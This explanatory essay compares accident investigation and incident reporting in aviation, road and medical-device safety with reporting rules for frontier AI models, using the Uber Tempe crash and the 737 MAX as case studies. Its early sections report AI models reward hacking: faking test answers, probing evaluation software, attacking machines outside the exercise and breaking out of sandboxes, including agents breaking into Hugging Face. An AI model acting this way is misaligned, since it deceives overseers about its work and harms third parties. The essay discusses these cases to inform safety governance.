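# Accident investigation, medical-device surveillance and the incident-reporting rules for frontier AI models

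## What incident systems do, and what makes a hazard belong to a model

An incident-reporting system is a set of rules and institutions through which people who know of an accident or near miss report it to somebody who can act on it. Aviation, medicine and other industries have run such systems for decades. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied nine such systems in the United States, including those for nuclear power, rail, dams and pesticides, to see what AI policy could borrow. By their count, only China and the European Union had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI (models that can perform many different tasks) as of July 2025. California followed later that year with SB 53, a law that applies to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models.

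The older incident systems developed around products. An airliner or a heart monitor has a known purpose and is sold for use in a known setting. A general-purpose model can be part of thousands of products at once, and its developer also uses it in-house before release. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own), the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It is unclear whether rules based on accidents in single products can catch a hazard that is present in every copy of a model.

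### Reporting, investigation and surveillance

Incident systems can involve three separate activities, though people often call all of them "reporting". Strictly, reporting means that somebody must tell an authority about an event. In an investigation, somebody with powers to obtain evidence finds out why the event happened. Surveillance means monitoring rates across many uses to find harm that occurs more often than it should.

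Suppose a hospital uses software to rank emergency patients by urgency, and the software ranks a certain kind of chest pain too low. If a nurse notices one case and files the form the law requires, but the authority does nothing with it, the case has been reported but not investigated. A health inspector who reads about a death in the newspaper could demand the software's logs and find the error, even if nobody had filed a report. An analyst who compares monthly figures could see that more patients are collapsing in the waiting room than a year ago, without knowing about any individual case or the cause.

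The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an AI monitor that is close to pure surveillance. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day supplies the events, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. Companies have no duty to report to the monitor, and it gives the OECD no power to ask them what went wrong. The surveillance is also limited because the monitor counts events in the news but not how often people use the systems concerned, so the OECD cannot calculate an incident rate from it.

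Each activity catches things that the others miss. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. The activities can also interfere with each other. Wei and Heim found that few systems manage both to learn from events and to punish those responsible, because staff who fear a fine will not volunteer their mistakes to the agency that imposes it.

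### Hazards in a product and hazards in a model

The fault in the hospital's software is an application-level hazard, a danger that arises from one product in one setting. Perhaps the vendor trained the software on patients unlike the ones this hospital sees. The danger is gone once the vendor corrects the tool. For a long time AI had few hazards of any other kind, because developers built a separate model for each problem. As *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (2025) puts it, "model and use were effectively one and the same." Foundation models changed this, because developers train them on broad data and then adapt them to many tasks. The same model may now summarise contracts, write software and answer patients' questions.

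A model-level hazard is a dangerous capability or tendency of a trained model, present in every product, test and copy that uses the model. A well-documented example is cheating on tasks, or reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by exploiting a weakness in how its work is checked. For instance, it may write the expected test answers into a program that does not otherwise work. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has seen models search the internet for solutions, attack computers that were not the target of the exercise, and probe the evaluation software for a leaked answer.

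The tendency to cheat appears to come from training. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two closely related models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, one of which had gone through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results. That model cheated substantially more on identical tasks. The comparison covers only one pair of models and shows only an association. But UK AISI, which found no clear trend in cheating as models become more capable, also concluded that training techniques substantially shape the behaviour.

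Suppose a firm builds a bookkeeping assistant on such a model and discovers that the assistant has been faking reconciliations. The firm can close that loophole, but the tendency remains in its own product and in thousands of others whose makers have never heard of the firm. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) raised the possibility that everything adapted from one model could fail in the same way, and allowed that constraints added during each adaptation might prevent this. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a set of machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts planted in them, tested a simple version of that remedy. A prompt that stressed valid work lowered the cheating rate by only about six percentage points, from above 50%. Model developers seem better placed to remove the tendency. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that cheating which users had reported in Anthropic's earlier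 Claude models no longer appeared in recent ones.

A single event can have causes in both the model and the product. For example, a model that tends to cheat does little damage in a product that gives it no tools, but much more in one that gives it a company's passwords. Even so, three features of model-level hazards cause problems for incident systems designed around products.

Every copy of a model shares a hazard that belongs to the model, so an event in one product is evidence about every other product built on it, including those with no reported incidents. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) warned that if a whole field came to build on one or a few foundation models, their quirks could produce systemic failures. Sidhu and colleagues list as an unsolved problem whether harm from one model across many separate deployments counts as one incident or many.

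The hazard may also stay latent until conditions bring it out. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play ten games of the word puzzle Wordle in a row, with memory carried over and a shortcut available. The models that cheated often found the shortcut only after several games, with wins and losses. Kimi K2.5 never cheated in these games, but it did on the tasks in *BAITBENCH*, at a rate of 20.8%, so testing it only on Wordle would have missed the hazard. That rate was the lowest of the seven agents tested on *BAITBENCH*, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest, 76.1%.

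Difficulty seems to be one of the conditions. *Coding or Cheating?* tested eight models on twenty tasks, and harder tasks tended to draw attempts to cheat from more models. *Breaking Bad* (2026) looked for a reason in models' internal activity and found a pattern that rises as reported failures accumulate. The pattern was stronger on average before runs in which a model cheated, and slightly damping it cut the cheating rate from 97% to 39% in one experiment. In one of the three models studied, though, the pattern marked failing runs but did not distinguish those that ended in cheating.

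Cheating can also spoil the tests that might reveal a hazard. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any publicly tested model before it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR's estimate of how long a task the model can handle ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how the evaluators treated the cheating, and METR considered the figures barely usable.

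A model-level hazard can also cause harm during internal use, before any release. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a paper for the OECD, Perset and Aranda (2024) noted that development alone can do harm, for example when training infringes copyright. Agents can do harm more directly, because a model being tested with tools and a network connection can act on other people's computers. METR (2026) collected incidents involving agents from developers' published safety documents, private reports from companies and its own tests. It assessed how far the agent in each case had knowingly exceeded its task, for example by breaking out of a sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which developers run tests. Such tests involve no customer, so monitoring that starts on the day of sale will miss them.

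### Near misses and the definition of an incident

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Safety engineers value near misses because they are common and often have the same causes as later accidents. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and fewer than 1% caused major harm. By another estimate, there are up to 300 near misses for every harmful event.

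On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines Flight 514 descended too early on its way into Dulles Airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain in Virginia. All 92 people aboard died. In its *Aircraft Accident Report, Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the crew decided to descend because unclear air traffic procedures had left pilots and controllers with different ideas of who was responsible for what. The crew had taken the words "cleared for the approach" as permission to go straight down to 1,800 feet. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and landed safely.

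Whether an event like United's counts as an incident depends on the definition, and an event outside the definition usually leaves no record to study. In the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, an "AI incident" is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of certain legal protections, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An "AI hazard" is an event that "could plausibly lead to" one of those harms. Perset and Aranda count near misses as hazards and add that a hazard may lie in a system's design or training, so the term could include model-level hazards.

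The AI Incident Database, a public archive that accepts submissions from anyone, defines incidents differently. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. An event counts as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. The editors record an incident if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. They file dangers that have not yet produced an event separately, as "issues", and normally leave errors that stay inside testing out of the incident records.

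If a frontier model tries to break out of a sandbox and the sandbox holds, the database would probably record no incident under the rule about outside factors, because the sandbox is a built-in safeguard. The OECD could call the same attempt a hazard. Legislators have mostly required actual harm, the EU for any "serious incident" under its AI Act and California for three of the four forms of "critical safety incident".

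One argument for the narrower wording is that a very low threshold can swamp an agency with reports of little use, as Wei and Heim point out. But Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argued in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, requested by the state's governor, that policy should also rest on simulation, adversarial testing and other evidence beyond observed harm. Their position seems stronger when the hazard is latent, because the model may be running in thousands of places by the time harm occurs.

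A broad definition is not enough to ensure that near misses are recorded. In an older sample of 100 cases coded for the AI Incident Database, 41 had caused harm, 15 were near misses and 44 were unclear, a very different mix from the hospital's. The hospital's figures came from its own reporting system, whereas the database relies on public sources, and near misses seldom make the news. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system of near-miss surveillance for AI.

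### Five questions for every case

Five questions bring out how incident systems differ, and United's near miss shows what hangs on each of them.

Incidents can go unreported because of gaps in what triggers the duty to report, and small gaps can matter as much as large ones. In 1974 US aircrews had to report faults in navigation and ground facilities, but the NTSB found that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, had no formal system for reporting unsafe flight procedures. Wei and Heim describe state laws that exempted thefts of encrypted data from notification, so companies kept quiet even when the thief had also taken the decryption key.

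The United crew reported the problem to their employer, which had begun a programme that January promising anonymity and no punishment. Witnesses told the NTSB that fear of punishment had kept others silent. In AI, the one who knows about a problem may be a user, the company that made the product or the developer of the underlying model, and users often won't know who that developer is. A European Commission poll cited by Wei and Heim found that 81% of consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency.

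United investigated the matter itself. It contacted the FAA at the Dulles tower and had several of its pilots read the approach chart. All of them interpreted it correctly, and United decided that it did not need to make a recommendation to the FAA. As an airline, it had no power to compel the FAA to explain its procedures. After the crash, the NTSB held a public hearing at which FAA officials testified.

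Investigators must choose the level at which to look for a cause. United sent its crews a notice reminding them to study the altitudes on their charts, which treated the problem as one of careful reading. The NTSB examined the vocabulary that controllers and pilots used across the country, and called for a common lexicon. An investigator of an AI incident faces the same choice. Someone who asks only what went wrong in the bookkeeping assistant will find a loophole there and miss any wider cause.

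United sent its notice to its own pilots, and no general channel existed to pass it on to TWA's. In May 1975 the FAA announced a confidential reporting programme for the whole of aviation and asked NASA, which does not regulate airlines, to run it. That programme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, had processed more than 338,000 reports by its twentieth anniversary without breaching a reporter's confidentiality, according to NASA ASRS's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996). A warning about a hazard in a model has to reach the developer, who can retrain the model, and everyone who runs the existing version. If the developer has published the model for download, copies on other people's machines stay unchanged until their owners replace them.

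## How the NTSB investigates: the 2018 Uber automated-car death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber automated test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and an employee sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB investigated the death much as it investigates plane crashes, and published the results in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The case shows how a procedure developed for aircraft accidents works when the failure is in software still under development.

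### From notification to recommendations

An aviation investigation normally starts with a legally required notification to the NTSB. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (1988), since amended several times, requires an aircraft's operator to notify the NTSB immediately after an accident. It defines an accident as an event, between the first boarding and the last disembarking, that kills or seriously injures someone or substantially damages the aircraft.

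The rule also lists serious incidents that operators must report at once even if nobody is hurt, such as a fire in flight, a failure of the flight controls or the loss of more than half the cockpit displays. A few entries are near misses. For example, an airline must report that its aircraft landed on a taxiway, or that a crew had to obey a collision-avoidance alarm to avert a substantial risk of hitting another aircraft. But no entry covers a crew that descends too low on approach and then lands safely, so the rule would not require an airline to report a repeat of United's near miss at Dulles.

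The operator must then preserve the evidence, including the wreckage, flight recorders, maintenance records, and internal documents and memoranda about the event. Until the NTSB takes custody, people may disturb the wreckage only to protect it from further damage, free the injured or protect the public.

The NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States but only selected highway crashes. The procedural rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) let it investigate any transport accident it judges catastrophic or part of a recurring problem. It was not required to investigate the Uber crash but chose to. It learned of the crash the next day and sent specialists in roads, vehicles, human performance and onboard recorders.

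An investigator-in-charge leads the team from the first day on site to the final report. Investigators may enter the site, copy records, take possession of wreckage and question anyone with relevant knowledge. If a company or witness refuses to cooperate, the NTSB can issue a subpoena, including for phones and medical records, that a federal court will enforce. The NTSB alone decides how and when anyone tests the evidence. These powers matter more than its fines, which for several kinds of violation could not exceed $1,850 in 2022.

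The NTSB had 416 employees in September 2025, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), and it responds to more than 1,300 new domestic accidents and incidents a year. Because its staff is small, it brings in outside expertise through the party system, which admits companies and public bodies to an investigation as technical participants. The FAA is automatically a party to aviation investigations. The NTSB has complete discretion over the other parties and accepts only those with expertise to contribute, as *The Party System* (2025) explains. In Tempe the parties were Uber's automated-driving division, two companies from the Volvo group, which had built the car, and the Arizona Department of Transportation.

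Parties work under the NTSB's orders. Their representatives may not hold legal positions or act for claimants or insurers. A party that reviews its own procedures because of the accident must give the NTSB the findings. A party may share information with its staff who need it to fix a safety problem, but it needs permission to release it more widely. The NTSB can expel a party that withholds information or ignores instructions.

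Each group of specialists writes a factual report, the parties check it for accuracy, and the NTSB places it in a public docket, the file of evidence on the case. The parties may also propose findings, a cause and recommendations, but they take no part in the analysis. The board's five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, then deliberate in a public meeting. They adopt findings, which are numbered conclusions from the evidence, and a probable cause, the formal statement of why the accident happened. They also issue safety recommendations to named organisations that could act on them. The Tempe investigation produced 19 findings and six recommendations.

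### Separation from regulators and from lawsuits

Congress created the NTSB in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation and made it independent in 1974. The NTSB cannot write safety rules or punish anyone who breaks them, but it can criticise the agencies that do, and the 1974 law authorised it to evaluate how well they work. The FAA takes part in aviation investigations and must share what it learns, but the rules exclude it from determining the probable cause, because a regulator might have to judge a design or procedure that it had itself approved.

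A second barrier separates investigations from lawsuits. The NTSB does not determine liability or blame, and a federal statute forbids using any part of its accident reports in a civil suit for damages over the accident. The statute is mainly meant to encourage candour, because without it, a manufacturer that helped investigators find a defect could have the resulting report used against it in court.

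This protection is limited. Party representatives sign an NTSB form certifying that they are not taking part to prepare for litigation, but the form also warns that the facts they learn may be used in court. The bar covers damages suits but not criminal trials, and the NTSB's usual priority over other federal investigators has an exception for suspected crimes. A witness who fears prosecution therefore has less reason to be frank than one who fears only a lawsuit.

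### The last six seconds

Uber's car was a Volvo XC90 with added cameras, radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The software sorted each object it detected into a class (vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other") and used the class to predict where the object would go. For instance, a vehicle in a traffic lane would probably continue along that lane. The software also used an object's previous positions, but it discarded them whenever it changed the object's class.

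The woman was crossing at night, under street lights and away from any crosswalk. The car was travelling at about 44 mph. NTSB investigators reconstructed this sequence from its data:

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path predicted; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
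| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; software holds back from braking |
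| 0.2 | Bicycle | Still in the car's path; alarm sounds and software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and a correct label alone might not have been enough. Uber had not designed the software to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks, so it could predict that someone would cross there only if it tracked the person and kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

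The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had designed it not to brake hard straight away. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.71 g), the software did nothing for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

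After the pause, the software would brake up to its limit only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and begin to slow the car gradually, without braking hard to reduce the impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Volvo's own emergency braking might have done better. Uber had switched it off during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize between commands from both. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its system turned on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

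The NTSB attributed the failure to the software's design, which made no allowance for jaywalking, discarded an object's history and restricted hard braking. This explanation doesn't depend on what the software wanted. The NTSB does use the word "goal", but only for the destination that the software assigned to other road users. Engineers could find and change each of these design features, and Uber changed all of them. In Uber's simulation with a later version, the software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time.

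Uber's software mistook a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle. The NTSB treated such errors as an expected limitation of a system under development. It asked why Uber had so few safeguards against their consequences, but did not explain why the software made this one. Investigators could take the same approach to AI models whose inner workings nobody fully understands, but a hazard in the model itself would remain.

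### The operator, the company and the state

The remaining safeguard was the operator. In-car video showed that she was looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Records from streaming companies showed that her account had been playing a television show throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its log showed no activity at that point. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and react in time to prevent the crash.

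The NTSB went on to ask why Uber had relied on one person with so little supervision. People are poor at monitoring automation, and they get worse as it fails less often, which researchers call automation complacency. The operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Uber filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the footage, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's.

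Uber's automated-driving division employed over 1,000 people but had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, did that job. Uber knew that people jaywalk. It trained its operators with motorised dummies that simulated pedestrians, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers. Yet the company was testing software that made no allowance for jaywalkers, on a route that its cars had driven about 50,000 times.

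Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars had 37 earlier crashes and other incidents in automated mode. Another vehicle hit Uber's car in 33 of them, and none involved Uber's car hitting a pedestrian. A regulator that looked only at past collisions would have had little reason to ask how the software handled pedestrians.

Arizona asked very little of developers. An order that the governor issued on 1 March 2018 required companies testing cars with nobody inside to give the state a written statement that the cars met certain conditions. Companies with an operator on board did not have to file one, so Uber filed nothing. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, invited developers to submit assessments of their own safety but neither required nor evaluated them. Sixteen developers had submitted one by the time of the NTSB's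 report, whereas 62 had permits to test in California.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone had distracted her. It listed as contributing factors Uber's weak risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight and the actions of the pedestrian, who crossed the road with methamphetamine in her blood.

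That ranking is open to criticism because someone who reads only the first sentence will conclude that a careless employee caused the death, although much of the analysis concerns her employer's decisions. The recommendations better show what the NTSB thought needed to change. Two went to NHTSA, two to Arizona, one to an association of state vehicle administrators and one to Uber. They called for developers to submit safety plans, for officials to evaluate those plans before or during testing, and for Uber to finish building a safety management system.

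The NTSB can request a response to its recommendations but cannot dictate what that response will be. In December 2019 the NTSB (2019) sent NHTSA two recommendations and requested a response within 90 days, and NHTSA (2020) replied on 6 March. Other bodies acted before the investigation ended. Pennsylvania's transport department drew on the Tempe crash in its July 2018 guidance for testing automated cars. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, but in November 2019 other companies could still test there exactly as Uber had.

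Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash. This was easy because Uber operated every car that used the software. Correcting a fault is much harder in an aircraft that many airlines fly, such as the Boeing 737 MAX.

### Can investigators trust the parties?

Under the party system, the companies with the most to lose take part in the investigation. RAND, a research institute that the NTSB had asked to review its methods, warned in 2000 that parties are often potential defendants in lawsuits over the same crash. Such a company has a motive to steer investigators away from its mistakes, and it usually knows far more than they do about how its product works.

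Uber supplied the data behind the second-by-second timeline of the Tempe crash. Investigators could check the car's movements against a separate record from Volvo's factory-fitted equipment, and the two agreed. They had no such check on the classifications, which came from Uber's system alone, and they relied on Uber to play the data back for them.

The simulations have a similar problem, because Volvo had an interest in showing that its brakes would have worked and Uber in showing that it had fixed its software. The NTSB also cited outside tests of Volvo's system. In one, Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the crash with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The NTSB cited no outside test of Uber's revised software.

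Defenders of the party system can reply that nobody understands a new machine as well as its maker, and that the NTSB does not have to take a party's word. It can subpoena records, and it publishes the factual reports so that outsiders can look for errors. The parties also have different interests and can check each other's accounts. Companies have a reason to cooperate because the NTSB can expel them from the group examining the evidence.

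This reply is convincing when there is physical wreckage or when another company holds some of the records. For example, police obtained streaming data that contradicted the operator's account of her phone use. The reply is less convincing when only the developer can produce or interpret the evidence, as may often be the case with a frontier model's logs. An AI equivalent of the NTSB would therefore need staff who could read those logs without the developer's help.

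### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

American aviation relies largely on voluntary reports for near misses that fall outside the mandatory list. The best-known channel is NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send reports to NASA instead of the FAA. NASA's analysts may call the reporter for more detail. They then remove names and other identifying details before adding the report to a public database. If a report suggests a serious hazard, they alert the FAA or others who could correct it.

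An FAA regulation bars the agency from using these reports to punish anyone, except for information about accidents and crimes, which the programme does not cover. The FAA will also normally waive the penalty if somebody broke a rule by mistake and told NASA within ten days. As a result, NASA hears about errors that nobody else noticed. It cannot tell from the reports how common those errors are, because reporting is voluntary. It also has no power to order a remedy.

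Such a reporting system depends on how others use the numbers as well as on protection for the person who reports. California requires companies that test automated cars to report each year how often the automated system disengages, either by itself or because the operator takes over. The NTSB noted a criticism that this could make testing more dangerous. A company could improve its figures by letting the software keep control in riskier situations, while a cautious company would look worse. NASA's public reports don't create this incentive because they don't identify the airline.

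### The 2025 collision near Reagan National Airport

On 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with a regional jet, American Airlines Flight 5342, near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, investigators found that the design of the airspace around the airport posed an intolerable risk.

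The authorities already had extensive data on near misses at the airport. When the NTSB examined FAA records after the crash, it found 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. The airport had about 944,000 commercial arrivals and departures in that period, or about 62 for each of these encounters. In 85 of them, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. Voluntary reports and other data going back to 2011 showed that a helicopter had set off an airliner's collision-avoidance system at least once a month.

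The reporting channels that United's crew had lacked in 1974 now existed, and the data had accumulated for years, but nobody had used them to remove the danger. Routine analysis could have found monthly collision-avoidance alarms involving helicopters at one airport, although the pattern is easier to see after a crash, when investigators know which airport and which kind of encounter to look for. More reporting would not have solved this problem unless somebody also had the job of studying the reports and the authority to change the routes.

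The NTSB issued urgent recommendations before it had determined a probable cause. In March 2025, less than two months after the collision, it recommended separating helicopters from airliners near the airport, and the Secretary of Transportation acted on the recommendations immediately. The NTSB held a three-day hearing that summer and concluded the investigation in early 2026, about a year after the collision. The final report contained 74 findings and 50 recommendations.

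The NTSB can only persuade others to carry out its recommendations, and a recipient that disagrees can refuse or delay. Even so, the NTSB credits the 15,682 safety recommendations it had issued by September 2025 with many of the safety features now in aircraft, cars and trains. Congress can turn a recommendation into a legal duty, as the NTSB hoped it would in this case.

In late March 2026 the House of Representatives was preparing to consider a revised bill, the ALERT Act. The NTSB, which had given the bill's sponsors technical advice, said in its *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026) that the bill would require the Departments of Transportation and Defense and the FAA to take actions that, once complete, would address the NTSB's recommendations. The House and Senate still had to reconcile the bill with a Senate proposal, the ROTOR Act, and the agencies would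 then have to carry out the required actions.

One of the measures at issue was ADS-B In, equipment that lets a crew receive the positions that nearby aircraft broadcast. The NTSB called its recommendation on this equipment longstanding, and 14 months after the collision Congress was still working on a law to implement it.

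## The Boeing 737 MAX: a design fault shared by a whole fleet

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed less than five months apart, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people aboard. In both crashes, software installed on every MAX pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. Regulators eventually had the software corrected across the fleet. The MAX is therefore the strongest evidence that a system based on investigating accidents can correct a hazard present in every copy of a product.

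### How MCAS worked

The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and Boeing mounted them higher and farther forward. At a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air), the new engines tended to push the nose up, and the control column felt lighter than regulations allow. Boeing compensated with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a flight-control software function that tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

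MCAS operated only when the pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. According to the FAA (2020), it moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, by up to 2.5 degrees, so a full command lasted about nine seconds.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time, so a single bent or miscalibrated sensor could trigger it needlessly. Pilots could interrupt it with the trim switches on the control wheel, but if the false reading persisted, MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switches. Each command moved the stabiliser further by a fixed amount, and after several commands the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the control column alone.

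A separate pair of cutout switches would disable MCAS altogether. Boeing had intended every MAX to warn the crew when the two sensors disagreed, but the warning worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Type certification is a regulator's approval of an aircraft design, and it covers every aircraft built to that design. The manufacturer must show through analysis, tests or both that the design meets the regulator's rules. The FAA approved the MAX in March 2017 by amending its certificate for the 737, a design it had first certified in 1967.

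As part of this process, Boeing listed the ways systems could fail and rated the severity of each failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The rating determines how strict the safety requirements are. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", meaning it might reduce the crew's control or add to their work.

That rating depended on how pilots would respond. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assumed that they would readily recognise the unwanted movement, counter it with the normal controls, retrim the aircraft immediately and follow a procedure they had memorised. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions, and Boeing used them for all its models.

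Boeing checked the rating in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it did not simulate a failed sensor. A false angle-of-attack reading also sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and makes the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The accident crews therefore faced several alarms at once, with no indication of which mattered most, while the simulator pilots had only the stabiliser movement to correct.

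Boeing had some evidence that its assumptions were wrong. In late 2012 one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and described the outcome as catastrophic. In its guidance, the FAA expected pilots to respond within four seconds. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee, describes the test and reports no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA or its customers about it. In 2016 Boeing also asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the crew manual. The FAA agreed, so most MAX pilots did not know about the system whose failures they were supposed to catch.

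### From the first crash to the second

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a replacement sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated. The left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. Over six minutes, the software pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The crew fully countered all but the last few pushes. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

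A different crew had encountered the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. They used the cutout switches, trimmed by hand and landed safely. In its account, the NTSB says the captain then told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light, but does not mention a report of the nose-down movements.

This near miss reassured the FAA, which concluded that an average crew with no prior knowledge could work out the problem and correct it using existing procedures. One success was weak evidence for that conclusion, given that the next crew had crashed.

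The FAA moved quickly from one aircraft to the whole fleet. It received an analysis of the flight recorder on 4 November, carried out a preliminary risk assessment the next day, and on 7 November issued an emergency airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to correct an unsafe condition. The FAA issues such directives when a product has an unsafe condition and other products of the same design are likely to have or develop it, so it did not have to wait for the same failure on a second aircraft.

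The directive required crews to follow an expanded procedure if the stabiliser moved by itself, including setting the cutout switches to CUTOUT and leaving them there for the rest of the flight. It did not change the software, and the FAA meant it as an interim measure while Boeing redesigned MCAS. The FAA had named MCAS in a draft of the directive but deleted the reference, and most pilots first learned of the system from a message that Boeing sent to airlines on 10 November.

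In an internal analysis completed on 3 December, the FAA estimated that without a fix to MCAS, the fleet would have more than 15 fatal crashes over its 30-year life, or about one every two years, killing over 2,900 people. The FAA assumed that the fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft and that only one crew in 100 would respond wrongly to the fault. When the analysis was completed, investigators knew of two Lion Air crews that had faced the fault, and one of them had crashed.

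The FAA expected a fix by July 2019 and let the MAX keep flying. Its administrator later defended this decision to Congress by saying the agency had thought the emergency directive was sufficient, Aerospace America reported. The estimate of one crash every two years, averaged over a much larger future fleet, may also have made another crash before July seem unlikely. But the estimate was reliable only if the assumption about pilots was, and that assumption came from the same optimistic view of pilots that had shaped the original certification. Meanwhile, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft with the same software.

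Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people aboard. Its left angle-of-attack sensor suddenly began to read about 59 degrees higher than the right. The crew discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data suggest they used them. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, and they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact the electric trim moved again, which suggests somebody had switched it back on, and MCAS then pushed the nose down once more.

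The crew were struggling to hold up the nose amid several alarms. Even if they departed from the procedure in the November directive, a remedy that depends on pilots performing perfectly in those conditions is a poor substitute for correcting the software.

### Grounding and return to service

By 12 March, authorities in China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries had grounded the MAX, forbidding operators to fly it. That evening the FAA said it had found no basis for grounding the aircraft. The next morning Boeing showed FAA officials that the flight paths of the two aircraft were similar, and that investigators had recovered a part from the Ethiopian wreckage whose position meant the flaps were up, as MCAS required to activate. The FAA grounded the MAX that afternoon.

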